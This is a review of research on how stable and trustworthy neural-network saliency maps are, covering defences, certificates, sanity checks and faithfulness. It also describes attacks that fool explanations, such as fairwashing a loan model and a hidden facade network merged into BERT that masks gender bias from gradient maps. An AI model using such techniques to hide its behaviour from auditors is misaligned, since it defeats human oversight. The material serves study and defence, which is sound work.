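Random noise is an easier test than a deliberate attack. Chen and colleagues tested similar defences against an attack designed to push the most important features out of the top $k$. The table shows the percentage of the top 50 pixels that stayed in the top 50. The MNIST network compares two images of digits.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
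|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.0 | 66.5 |
| Weight decay | 59.1 | 64.2 |
| Softplus | 62.9 | 67.2 |
| Hessian penalty, estimated | 85.2 | 77.1 |
| Adversarial training, one attack step | 56.0 | 61.6 |
| R2ET | 85.7 | 75.0 |
| R2ET-mm | 85.3 | 78.0 |

On images, weight decay and softplus training barely helped against this attack, while the Hessian penalty helped considerably. On three tabular data sets, softplus training helped, but the Hessian penalty slightly lowered the overlap.

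Chen and colleagues attribute such inconsistency to the gaps between the features' scores, which curvature penalties do not take into account. Suppose that pixel $i$ has a higher score than pixel $j$, and that the attacker can change the image by a length of at most $\epsilon$. If $H_i$ is the gradient of pixel $i$'s score, the attacker can reduce the gap between the two scores by at most $\epsilon$ times the largest nearby value of $\|H_i - H_j\|$. Their method, R2ET, therefore rewards large gaps between the top $k$ features and the rest, as well as penalising the Hessian. A variant, R2ET-mm, compares only the pairs of features most likely to swap places. Neither R2ET nor R2ET-mm was best on every data set.

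Adversarial training on explanations alters each training image to change its saliency map, then trains the network on the altered image. The version in the table lowered the overlap on both image data sets, but it is a weak test of the idea. To save time, Chen and colleagues used only one attack step per image, and their loss penalised misclassification of the altered images but not changes in the maps. They estimate that a full version would take *m* times as long as R2ET, where *m* is the number of attack steps.

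Results also conflict on whether adversarial training against ordinary attacks on the prediction makes explanations robust. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) observed in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* that it did not, but in experiments by Mehrpanah and colleagues it reduced the sensitivity of ResNet-50's saliency maps by about two thirds.

### Robustness from a large learning rate

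Mehrpanah and colleagues (2026) propose training with a learning rate close to the highest at which training remains stable. This defence needs no penalty and, for gradient maps, no new architecture. Large steps overshoot narrow minima of the loss, so training tends to settle where the loss changes little as the weights change.

Flatness with respect to the weights carries over to the image because the first layer multiplies the two together. If $W$ is that layer's weight matrix, changing the image $x$ by $\delta$ has the same effect as changing $W$ by $W \delta x^\top / \|x\|^2$. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that a higher learning rate lowers the expected curvature with respect to the image, under assumptions that include a smooth loss and nearly converged training.

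They compared this approach with alternatives on Imagenette. Their sensitivity score measures how far an attack moves the gradient map, up to a maximum of 2. The gradient penalty discourages long input gradients, and sharpness-aware minimisation trains against the worst small change to the weights.

| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
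|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Smoother units from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smoother units added afterwards | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |
| Gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training on predictions | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

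Training with the large learning rate was nearly as accurate as using the gradient penalty and took about a quarter of the compute. The gain over ordinary training is partly due to a cautious baseline, since Mehrpanah and colleagues chose a base learning rate low enough for all the alternatives to train. Their attack gets no signal when hidden ReLUs switch on or off, so the sensitivities measured for ResNet-50 may be too low.

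The transformer became unstable when every layer used a high learning rate, so its final classification layer used a rate ten times lower than the rest. Higher rates did not make its attention maps more robust, because they concentrate the attention on fewer patches, which lets an attacker shift it further. Replacing softmax attention with an unnormalised form restored the robustness benefit, but this changes the architecture and rules out existing pre-trained weights.

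### What a certificate guarantees

All the test results so far depend on which attacks researchers tried. A certificate instead covers every change to the image up to a stated size. Levine and colleagues obtain one for a variant of SmoothGrad. In the saliency map for each noisy copy of the image, they set the top-scoring fraction of pixels to 1 and the rest to 0. Averaging these maps gives each pixel a score $z$, the share of noisy copies in which it falls in that top fraction.

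Let the noise have standard deviation $\sigma$ and let the attacker change the image by a Euclidean length of at most $\rho$. A pixel with score $z$ is certain to stay ahead of every pixel whose score is no higher than

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(z) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\Big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.2$ and $\rho = 0.03$, for example, a pixel with a score of 0.80 stays ahead of any pixel scoring 0.70 or less. The attack can lower one score and raise another, which accounts for the factor of 2.

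Levine and colleagues turn this into a guarantee about the top $K$ pixels. If the pixel ranked $i$ is certain to stay ahead of the pixel ranked $2K - i$, at least $i$ of the original top $K$ remain there. To leave fewer than $i$, the attacker would have to move at least $K - i + 1$ other pixels into the top $K$. At least one of these would come from below rank $2K - i$ and overtake a pixel from the original top $i$, which the certificate rules out.

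In practice, the scores are estimated from a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. With the usual 50 copies of a standard ImageNet image, two scores would have to differ by at least 0.79 to certify anything, so Levine and colleagues use 8,192 copies. Even then, ordinary SmoothGrad scores gave no useful guarantee. Setting the top 1 per cent of scores to 1 largely solved the problem, which suggests that a few extreme values had squeezed the others together.

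The guarantee covers only very small changes. Their ImageNet experiments limit the length of the change to $\rho = 0.03$, with input values scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the 150,528 input numbers, this allows each to change by about a fiftieth of one of the 255 brightness steps. An attacker who may change every number by 8 steps, as in the experiments of Ghorbani and colleagues, can make a change of length about 12.

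Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify individual pixels instead of an overlap. They divide each noisy map into its top $K$ per cent and the rest. If a pixel falls in the same group with probability above $\tau$, they certify it as important or unimportant for all changes to the input shorter than $\sigma \Phi^{-1}(\tau)$. Otherwise, they leave it uncertified. With $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, this bound is about 0.10.

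Both kinds of certificate apply to any attribution method with suitably scaled scores and require no knowledge of the network's internals. Their guarantees cover the smoothed map, not the original. Because the guarantees hold no matter how much the activations change, they don't show where an attack acts.

### Stable maps that carry no information

A procedure that always highlights the centre of the image would pass every stability test and receive a perfect certificate. The ResNet-50 with smoother units added after training comes close to this, with a sensitivity of 0.00 and an accuracy no better than chance. Curvature penalties taken to the extreme have a similar problem, because a network with no curvature is linear and its gradient map for a given class is the same for every image. Such a map would be faithful to the network but useless for explaining individual decisions.

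β-smoothing raises a different concern. Dombrowski and colleagues observed in 2019 that gradient maps computed with a small β come to resemble those of guided backpropagation, LRP and pattern attribution. Their 2020 paper cites evidence that many methods of this kind fail sanity checks, which test whether a map changes when someone randomises the network's weights or the training labels. A smoothed map might therefore be steadier partly because it depends less on what the network has learned.

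Measurements of faithfulness provide a partial answer. When Satkiewicz and colleagues smoothed the backward pass, the maps became steadier and their faithfulness score rose. Chen and colleagues tested R2ET's maps with three faithfulness measures and describe the maps as faithful. Rieger and Hansen report that averaged maps agree with human annotations, but this is weaker evidence because a network may not rely on the parts of an image that people consider important.

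Anani and colleagues compared 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet networks. To test faithfulness, they progressively deleted the pixels certified as important and recorded how far the network's confidence fell. To test localisation, they arranged images of different classes in a grid and measured how much of the certified importance fell on the image of the class being explained. An uninformative map would do poorly on both tests, however stable it was. LRP and RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records how the output changes, offered the best balance of robustness, localisation and faithfulness. However, deleting pixels in the faithfulness test creates images unlike those in the training data, so some of the fall in confidence may reflect their unfamiliarity rather than the loss of evidence.

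## Identical activations with different heatmaps, and different activations with the same heatmap

A network's heatmap can change while its hidden activations stay exactly the same, and it can stay almost the same while the activations change completely. The clearest examples come from changing the network or its input encoding rather than altering a single image.

### Shifting the inputs and correcting the bias

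Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, construct two networks that differ only in how they code images. The first receives an image $x$. The second receives $x + m$, where $m$ is the same list of numbers for every image. A unit in the first hidden layer of the first network computes $w \cdot x + b$. Its counterpart in the second network has the same weights but a bias of $b - w \cdot m$, so it computes

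$$w \cdot (x + m) + b - w \cdot m = w \cdot x + b$$

The shift cancels, so the first hidden layer has the same activations in both networks. The later weights and biases are the same, so every later activation and output matches. The gradient is also identical, because the networks have the same weights and on/off pattern.

Gradient × Input can produce different heatmaps for identical activations. Suppose a single ReLU unit has weights $w = (1, 2)$, a bias of 0 and the input $x = (0.5, 0.25)$. Its activation is 1, its gradient is (1, 2), and its Gradient × Input map is (0.5, 0.5). If every input is shifted by (−1, −1), this input becomes (−0.5, −0.75), and raising the bias to 3 compensates for the shift. The activation is still 1, because −0.5 − 1.5 + 3 = 1, and the gradient is still (1, 2). But the map changes to (−0.5, −1.5), as if both features lowered the output and the second had three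 times the effect of the first.

This shift can easily occur in practice because some software codes black as 0 and white as 1, while other software might use −1 and 0. Kindermans and colleagues compared these two codings on MNIST, using a network with layers of 1,024 ReLU units that was 98.3 per cent accurate under either coding.

| Method | Same map under both codings? |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | yes |
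| Guided backpropagation | yes |
| PatternNet, which replaces the weights with patterns learned from data | yes |
| Gradient × Input | no |
| Integrated Gradients, all-zero baseline | no |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | yes |
| LRP | no |
| Pattern attribution | yes |

Kindermans and colleagues propose that saliency methods should satisfy *input invariance*, meaning that a transformation of the input should affect the saliency map only as much as it affects the model's response. SmoothGrad met this requirement when the method it averaged did, and failed it otherwise.

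For Integrated Gradients, the failure is less serious than it looks. In the second coding, an all-zero baseline is a white image instead of a black one. The shifted unit in the example has an activation of 3 at this baseline, so the attributions (−0.5, −1.5) correctly sum to the change from 3 to 1. They explain how the input differs from a white image rather than a black one, so a heatmap shown without its baseline is easy to misread. If the baseline moves to (−1, −1) along with the data, the attributions return to (0.5, 0.5).

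An attacker can also choose a shift that draws a picture. To make the Gradient × Input map of one digit match a target $T$, Kindermans and colleagues set

$$m_i = \frac{T_i}{\partial S_c / \partial x_i} - x_i$$

The shifted pixel is then $T_i$ divided by the gradient, so multiplying it by the gradient gives $T_i$. They limited each entry of the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit remained visible. A hand-drawn cat appeared in the maps from Gradient × Input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with either baseline. A uniform black baseline no longer helps because the shift now differs from pixel to pixel. Pattern attribution kept its original map because its patterns depend on how the data vary, which adding the same shift to every image does not change. Subtracting the shift before computing the map would also work, but only against this kind of transformation.

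### Gradients that point off the data

A constant shift cannot change a plain gradient map, but an attacker can change the map without affecting the activations by altering weights in directions in which the data never vary. Suppose that $x_2$ is 0 in all the data. Two ReLU units that compute $x_1$ and $x_1 + 10x_2$ then have equal activations on every data point, but when they are active, their gradients are (1, 0) and (1, 10). The second gradient assigns most of the importance to $x_2$, even though $x_2$ never changes.

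This extends to whole networks. If the data lie on a flat surface, an attacker can add any multiple of a direction perpendicular to that surface to each first-layer unit's weights and adjust the unit's bias to compensate, which leaves every hidden activation on the data exactly the same.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* illustrates the danger with a bank that scores loan applicants using weights of 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income. The bank adds a third feature, tax paid, which always equals 0.4 times income, and adds 1,000 × (0.4 × income − tax) to the score. This term is zero for every applicant, so no decision changes. But the weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax, so gender almost disappears from the explanation. In a Gradient × Input map, income and tax receive huge attributions of opposite sign that nearly cancel.

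Photographs lie on a curved surface whose exact shape nobody knows. If the surface has $d$ dimensions and an image has $D$ input numbers, an attacker can bring the gradient map within a mean squared error of $d/D$ of any chosen target just by choosing the slopes at right angles to the surface. This bound assumes maps scaled so that no entry exceeds 0.5 in absolute value. Since $d$ is usually far smaller than $D$, the attacker controls almost the whole map.

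To build such a network in practice, the researchers fine-tuned a copy $\tilde{g}$ of the original network $g$ to minimise

$$\sum_x \|g(x) - \tilde{g}(x)\|^2 + \gamma \sum_x \|E_{\tilde{g}}(x) - T\|^2$$

where the target $T$ was a picture of the number 42. They used VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 and smaller convolutional networks for MNIST and FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. The manipulated maps had a structural similarity to the target of about 0.8, even on test images. Accuracy fell by at most 0.24 percentage points on MNIST and FashionMNIST and by 0.4 to 0.9 points on CIFAR-10. A single manipulated network could mislead the plain gradient, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients.

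The loss keeps the outputs close but does not constrain the hidden activations, which the researchers did not measure. The experiments therefore show that nearly equal outputs can have very different maps, but not that the activations stayed the same, as they do in the flat example.

The proposed remedy projects the map onto the data surface, which removes the part perpendicular to that surface. In the two-feature example, both gradients become (1, 0). For MNIST and FashionMNIST, the researchers estimated the surface near each image by fitting a 30-dimensional flat surface to the image and its nearest neighbours in the training set. CIFAR-10 images were too far apart for this, so the researchers trained autoencoders, networks that compress images into short codes and reconstruct them. They then approximated the surface using the directions in which the reconstruction moves when the code changes.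 This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and the researchers expect ImageNet to be harder still.

After projection, the maps of the original and manipulated networks looked alike. Attacks trained directly against the projected maps were also much less successful. However, unlike the full gradient, a projected map omits how the network responds to changes that take an image off the surface.

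### Fine-tuning a network to change its maps

The fairwashing experiments built on *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019). Heo, Joo and Moon fine-tuned ImageNet networks with the usual classification loss plus a penalty on the heatmaps. One penalty made the heatmaps highlight a fixed region such as the border, another lowered the importance of the pixels that originally scored highest, and a third moved the heatmaps' centre of mass. A fourth swapped the "African elephant" and "firetruck" heatmaps with each other in collages containing both.

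The table shows the percentage of 10,000 validation images or, for the swap, 200 collages on which fine-tuning against Grad-CAM succeeded. The researchers chose the thresholds for success.

| Aim | VGG19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight a fixed region | 89.2 | 97.3 | 81.8 |
| Drain the top pixels | 96.0 | 99.9 | 98.3 |
| Move the centre of mass | 81.0 | 67.3 | 72.7 |
| Swap, elephant map | 1.0 | 76.0 | 4.0 |
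| Swap, firetruck map | 70.0 | 87.5 | 0.0 |

Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 2.7 percentage points. Fine-tuning against LRP often changed Grad-CAM maps as well, but fine-tuning against Grad-CAM changed LRP maps less often. SmoothGrad was harder to manipulate, and a visually convincing result lowered top-5 accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images for which the correct class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

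Heo and colleagues did not hold the activations fixed or measure them. In ResNet-50, the Grad-CAM channel weights come directly from the output weights, so fine-tuning must have changed the activations, the output weights or both. The success rates don't show which of these changed.

One experiment tested whether the manipulated DenseNet-121 still relied on the same pixels as the original. Disturbing pixels in the order of importance given by the original map reduced both networks' confidence at almost the same rate. In both networks, confidence fell more slowly when pixels were disturbed in the manipulated map's order than in random order, which suggests that the manipulated map was wrong about which pixels mattered to either network. But two networks can respond similarly to disturbed pixels and still have different activations.

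### A second network inside the first

Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, found a way to change the map while holding the original activations fixed. They worked with BERT, a transformer that processes text, and added a small "facade" network $g$ that receives the same words. If $a_j$ is word $j$'s share of the total attribution and $A$ is the set of words the attacker wants to highlight, the facade's training minimises

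$$-\lambda \sum_{j \in A} a_j - H\big(g(x)\big)$$

The entropy $H$ is highest when the facade gives every class the same probability, so training produces a network with steep gradients at the chosen words but nearly equal probabilities for all classes. Adding its output to BERT's hardly changes the predictions, but its gradients dominate the saliency map.

To hide the facade, the attacker merges the two networks layer by layer. If $W$ is a weight matrix in BERT and $W_g$ its counterpart in the facade, the merged layer has the matrix

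$$\begin{pmatrix} W & 0 \\ 0 & W_g \end{pmatrix}$$

The zeros prevent either network from affecting the other before the outputs are added. BERT's activations stay exactly the same, with the facade's 256 activations beside them in each layer. Someone who measured only the original units would find an activation distance of zero. The design resembles the hidden channel that Viering and colleagues added to VGG-16. An attacker could also shuffle the units and replace the zeros with small random numbers, but the original activations would then change slightly.

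The table shows how often the first word received the highest score, before and after merging, when the facade was designed to highlight it. The gradient method here multiplies the gradient by the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word.

| Task | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging sentiment | 8.3% → 99.5% | 7.9% → 98.3% | 2.2% → 2.8% |
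| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.6% → 98.3% | 1.1% → 97.1% | 0.3% → 2.5% |
| Answering questions | 0.5% → 49.0% | 0.4% → 62.7% | 5.6% → 5.6% |
| Identifying a profession from a biography | 5.8% → 97.4% | 6.4% → 87.9% | 1.0% → 2.9% |

The merged networks made the same predictions as the originals for 99 per cent of the sentiment examples and 98 per cent of the sentence pairs.

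Completeness made Integrated Gradients much more robust. The facade's output is nearly constant, so its attributions nearly sum to zero, and a slope that is steep only at the input has little effect on the average along the line. Completeness does not guarantee protection, however, because large attributions of opposite sign could still cancel. When Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned the sentiment model to have small gradients, the first word ranked highest in 47.8 per cent of the Integrated Gradients maps. That fine-tuning changed the original weights, so the activations were no longer fixed in this variant.

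A facade also concealed gender bias in a classifier that decides whether a biography describes a surgeon or a physician. In the gradient maps, the average attribution to a gendered pronoun fell from 15 per cent above that of a typical word to 56 per cent below it. The original units still processed the pronouns exactly as before, so the network remained biased.

### Replacing the weights with random numbers

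A map can also stay the same when the activations change. For example, multiplying the incoming weights and bias of a ReLU unit by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten makes its activation ten times as large, but the network still computes the same function and has the same input gradient for every image. The map should stay the same in this case. A map that stays the same when the function changes is more worrying. ADV² produces such maps for particular images by finding activations that change the prediction but preserve the map, and some attribution methods produce them even without an attacker.

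Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this by replacing trained weights with random ones. In the cascading test, they randomised one more layer or block at a time, starting from the output, until no trained weights were left. In the independent test, they randomised a single layer and kept the trained weights in the others. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. A method that explains what a network has learned should produce different maps for all these networks than for one trained normally.

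Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps changed when they randomised a network's weights. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies it by the Grad-CAM map. For a network trained to estimate a child's age from an X-ray, guided backpropagation produced practically the same map after they had randomised every weight. They compare such methods to edge detectors, which draw plausible outlines of objects without using a trained network.

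Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed that a bug in the code had kept the guided backpropagation maps identical even when the early layers were random. Comparisons with fully randomised networks, including the X-ray example, may therefore exaggerate the similarity. In their own tests, guided backpropagation still ignored changes to the last layer, which alone makes it unreliable for explaining why the network chose one class over another.

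### Why some backward rules ignore later layers

Sixt and colleagues found the same failure in several other methods, including the version of LRP that counts only positive contributions. This version passes relevance from each layer to the one below by multiplying it by a matrix $Z_l$ that contains no negative numbers. The map for an output vector $v$ is therefore

$$Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n v$$

Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix, which turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector. The later layers can therefore change the map's overall strength or sign but not its pattern.

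Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes 70 per cent of its relevance to the unit directly below and 30 per cent to the other. Relevance that starts at the left unit, (1, 0), becomes (0.7, 0.3) after one layer, (0.58, 0.42) after two and (0.505, 0.495) after five. Relevance that starts at the right unit becomes (0.495, 0.505) after five layers, so the map barely depends on which output it is supposed to explain. Negative entries can prevent this averaging, which is why the ordinary gradient does not have the same problem.

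Sixt and colleagues measured the effect in VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small CIFAR-10 network, using 200 images for each. They started the backward pass from two random vectors and calculated the cosine similarity of the results at each layer. For nearly all the modified rules, the similarity reached at least 0.99. Maps for the correct class and a randomly chosen class had a structural similarity close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for methods without the problem. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the LRP maps for the two animals were almost identical.

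DeepLIFT was the exception among the modified rules because it lets positive and negative relevance affect each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT's maps also converged. Guided backpropagation needs a different explanation because it applies a ReLU to the backward signal, so its backward pass is not a simple product of matrices. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a single explanation for several such methods, based on an alignment that builds up from layer to layer. Under this explanation, changing the weights does change the map if it destroys the alignment.

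The later layers have little influence on the heatmap's pattern in the positive-weights version of LRP, which may also explain part of the stability under noise that Dombrowski and colleagues measured for this version. The targeted attack on it therefore probably worked mainly by changing pixel values and activations in the early layers, although nobody measured this.

### What the randomisation tests can show

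Whether a saliency method passes a randomisation test can depend on whether researchers compare the maps' signed or absolute values. Adebayo and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input maps still showed the outline of a bird after they had randomised many blocks of the network. The rank correlation between the original and randomised maps remained substantial when they used absolute values, but with signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

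The visible outline comes from the image itself. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) removed the factor $(x - x')$ from Integrated Gradients. In an image classifier with random weights, this roughly halved the structural similarity to the original map. In a BERT sentiment classifier, the maps changed immediately with or without the factor. Kokhlikyan and colleagues suggest this is because word embeddings have no visible structure comparable to an image's, and because positive and negative scores cancel when added up for each word.

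Whether a trained network and a random one produce different heatmaps also depends on the task. A trained network's heatmap should highlight the digit in an MNIST image, but a random network's may do the same simply because nothing else is in the picture. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore designed tasks in which only part of the image was relevant. In one, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The trained network's guided backpropagation map focused on the espresso, while a random network's map highlighted both halves.

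This does not contradict the findings about later layers. A fully random network also has random early layers, so Yona and Greenfeld show only that guided backpropagation depends on some of the network's weights, which need not be in the last layer.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object that the cascading test rewards noise. Structural similarity includes the factor

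$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of two maps within a small window, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Unrelated maps have a covariance of about zero, so a method that produced fresh random noise each time would get an almost perfect result. Gradients of ReLU networks look rather like noise, which gives them an advantage in the test. The problem affects other similarity measures as well. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, cites low rank and Pearson correlations after randomisation as evidence that its maps reflect what the model sees, but random noise would also produce low correlations.

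Binder and colleagues also point out that randomising from the top leaves the activations in the lower layers unchanged. If those layers do not respond to a pixel, nothing above them can either, so a faithful map should give that pixel little importance both before and after randomisation. Channels with large activations also tend to keep contributing strongly, even through random weights. When they randomised VGG-16 from layer 12 up, the LRP maps still highlighted the outline of a fish but not the grass. Some of the similarity that this test counts against a method may therefore correctly reflect unchanged activations.

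A method that fails the test can still be useful. When Binder and colleagues covered parts of images with blurred patches, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP predicted the effect on the output better than the plain gradient, Gradient × Input or Integrated Gradients did. But most ImageNet photographs show one main object, so a map can predict these effects well by highlighting that object, even if it would look the same for any other class.

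A heatmap depends on the weights, the baseline and the backward rule as well as the hidden activations. For methods that multiply by the input, it also depends on the pixel values. Equal activations are strong evidence that the gradient map is unchanged only when the weights are also the same. A stable map is evidence of stable activations only in layers the attribution method responds to.

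## Whether the explanation failed or the model's reasoning changed

When an input attack changes a saliency map but not the label, the attribution method may have explained the same decision in two different ways. Alternatively, the network may have reached the same label in a different way, in which case a faithful map should change. Both interpretations rely on the idea of a network's reasoning, roughly the computation that leads from input to prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers have no standard way to define this reasoning or to compare two instances of it.

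### The argument for stable maps

In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) argue that similar inputs should have similar explanations. In one of their examples, a ResNet labels a photograph "bull mastiff" with a probability of 0.7308. They found an almost indistinguishable version of the photograph for which the probability was 0.7307 but the gradient map was very different.

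They give two reasons for wanting stability. An explanation that is supposed to hold around an input should stay roughly constant near it. And anyone who uses the explanation as a simple substitute for the network, to predict its output on slightly different inputs, needs the substitute to work for those inputs too. These reasons explain why unstable maps are less useful, but they don't show that the network computed both predictions in the same way.

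To conclude that an unstable method misrepresents the network, we also need to assume that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the prediction assumption. If it is true, a method that gives different explanations for similar inputs and outputs is unfaithful. They found that much of the literature relies on this assumption but left open whether it is sound. They add that it is better suited to disproving faithfulness than to proving it, because one counterexample is enough for a disproof, while a proof might require checking every possible input.

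A comparison by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggests that the model is at least partly responsible for unstable explanations. They tested LIME and SHAP, which score features by feeding altered copies of the input to the model. Both methods gave stable explanations for a linear classifier, but their explanations for a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring inputs.

### The argument that the reasoning changed

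A correct explanation can change abruptly. *ExSum* (2022) describes a decision tree that first sends an input down one of two branches, depending on whether one feature is above or below a threshold. Two inputs with values of 2.99 and 3.01 for that feature can end up on different branches, where the tree may use entirely different features. A correct explanation should then differ between the two inputs, even if both get the same label.

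*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) makes the same argument about neural networks. Ordinary adversarial attacks show that a network can process two inputs very differently even when people see no important difference between them. Explanation attacks also require the predicted label to stay the same, but this is a weak constraint, because a network guessing at random between two classes would meet it half the time.

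To test this, Ju and colleagues needed to observe a model's reasoning without an attribution method, since the reliability of those methods was in dispute. They trained a model with two parts. An extractor reads a sentence and selects some of its words, and a classifier predicts the label from those words alone. The classifier receives the words themselves rather than the extractor's activations, which could carry information about the rest of the sentence. If the extractor selects different words for two sentences, the classifier must have used different information. Selecting the same words does not show that the reasoning was the same, because the classifier could process them in different ways.

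On SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, the extractor selected 20 per cent of the words and the model was 85.6 per cent accurate. Ju and colleagues then replaced words with synonyms, searching for replacements that kept the predicted label but changed the selection as much as possible. They compared the selections before and after with an F1 score, counting a synonym as the same word as the original. The score is 1 if the selections are identical and 0 if they share no words.

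| Share of words replaced | Similarity of selected words | Sentences with no selected word in common |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.32 | 31.8% |
| 20% | 0.18 | 50.5% |

The similarity was higher, between 0.37 and 0.52, on MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The extractor selected 40 per cent of the words in that task.

These results show that a model can give two similar sentences the same label for different reasons. They don't show how often explanation attacks exploit this, because Ju and colleagues searched directly for different selections rather than different saliency maps.

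The results may also not apply to ordinary networks, which have no step that keeps some words and discards the rest. Suppose a review calls a film both "superb" and "moving". The extractor might select only one of these words, so a slight change in how it ranks them could replace one with the other. An ordinary classifier can use both words and shift its reliance on them gradually. The classifier here also receives only three words from a 15-word sentence, so a few changes could remove all overlap between the old and new selections. Because the extractor processes the whole sentence, the discarded words can still affect the prediction by influencing which words it selects.

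### Holding more than the label fixed

Some attacks constrain much more than the predicted label. The targeted attack of Dombrowski and colleagues penalises any change in the output vector, and the version in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* preserves the class scores. A network guessing at random would almost never reproduce a thousand class scores, so the comparison with guessing does not apply to these attacks. A nearly constant output makes a change in reasoning less likely but does not rule it out, because different activations can produce the same scores.

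Ju and colleagues suggest testing attribution methods on networks trained to resist adversarial attacks, because the reasoning of these networks should be more consistent across similar inputs. They also suggest excluding low-confidence predictions. But, as with other defences that retrain the network, a steadier map would not show what caused the original instability. Excluding low-confidence predictions would probably not remove cases like the bull mastiff prediction, which has a probability of 0.73.

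### Accurate about the gradient or about the decision

A saliency map can represent the gradient accurately without accurately explaining the model's decision. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) distinguishes two definitions of faithfulness. Under gradient matching, an explanation is faithful if it is close to the gradient. Under function matching, it is faithful if a linear approximation based on it accurately predicts the network's output for other inputs. A correctly computed gradient map is perfectly faithful under gradient matching, both before and after an attack.

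The two-unit network from the discussion of ReLU flips shows the difference. Its output is 1 at both (1, 1) and (0.99, 0.996), but its gradient is (1, 0) at the first input and (−9, 10) at the second. A user who relies on these gradients to predict the effect of changing $x_2$ by 0.1 would predict no change in the output at the first input and a change of 1 at the second.

| Input | Gradient for $x_2$ | Predicted effect of raising $x_2$ | Actual effect | Predicted effect of lowering $x_2$ | Actual effect |
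|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.996) | 10 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −0.01 |

Both gradients are exactly right for very small steps, but each is badly wrong about one of these larger steps. The map from before the attack is therefore no better a guide than the map from after it. The network responds to the larger steps in almost the same way at both inputs, so its behaviour has changed much less than the large change in the gradient suggests.

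A score of 5 for $x_2$ at both inputs would match neither gradient, but it would halve the mean squared error of the predictions, from 0.45 to 0.23 at the first input and from 0.49 to 0.25 at the second. Smoothing can therefore make a map steadier and more accurate about the function. Subhash and colleagues cite several methods that do this by averaging explanations over the region around an input.

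*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) turns this kind of prediction error into a general measure. For an explanation $\phi$ and a random change $I$ to the input, the infidelity is

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi \cdot I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Robust infidelity is the highest infidelity that a small change to $x$ can produce. A theorem in the paper sets a lower limit on it when the explanation is much more sensitive to such changes than the function is. This supports a narrower version of the stability argument, that a map that changes far more than the function must predict the function poorly somewhere nearby, whatever we assume about the network's reasoning. Since the measure uses only outputs, it can't show whether the activations changed.

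People who look at heatmaps usually want to know what mattered to the model's decision. A clinician who examines the bright region first, as in the example from Ghorbani and colleagues, assumes that this part of the scan mattered. A heatmap that correctly shows the local gradient can still mislead this clinician.

What the map should show also depends on its purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider a network that relies both on the object in a photograph and on background noise whose relevance varies from image to image. Someone debugging the network needs to see the noise. For someone who also wants to understand the subject of the photograph, they recommend showing only the features that the network uses consistently, which may require the explanation to be more stable than the network.

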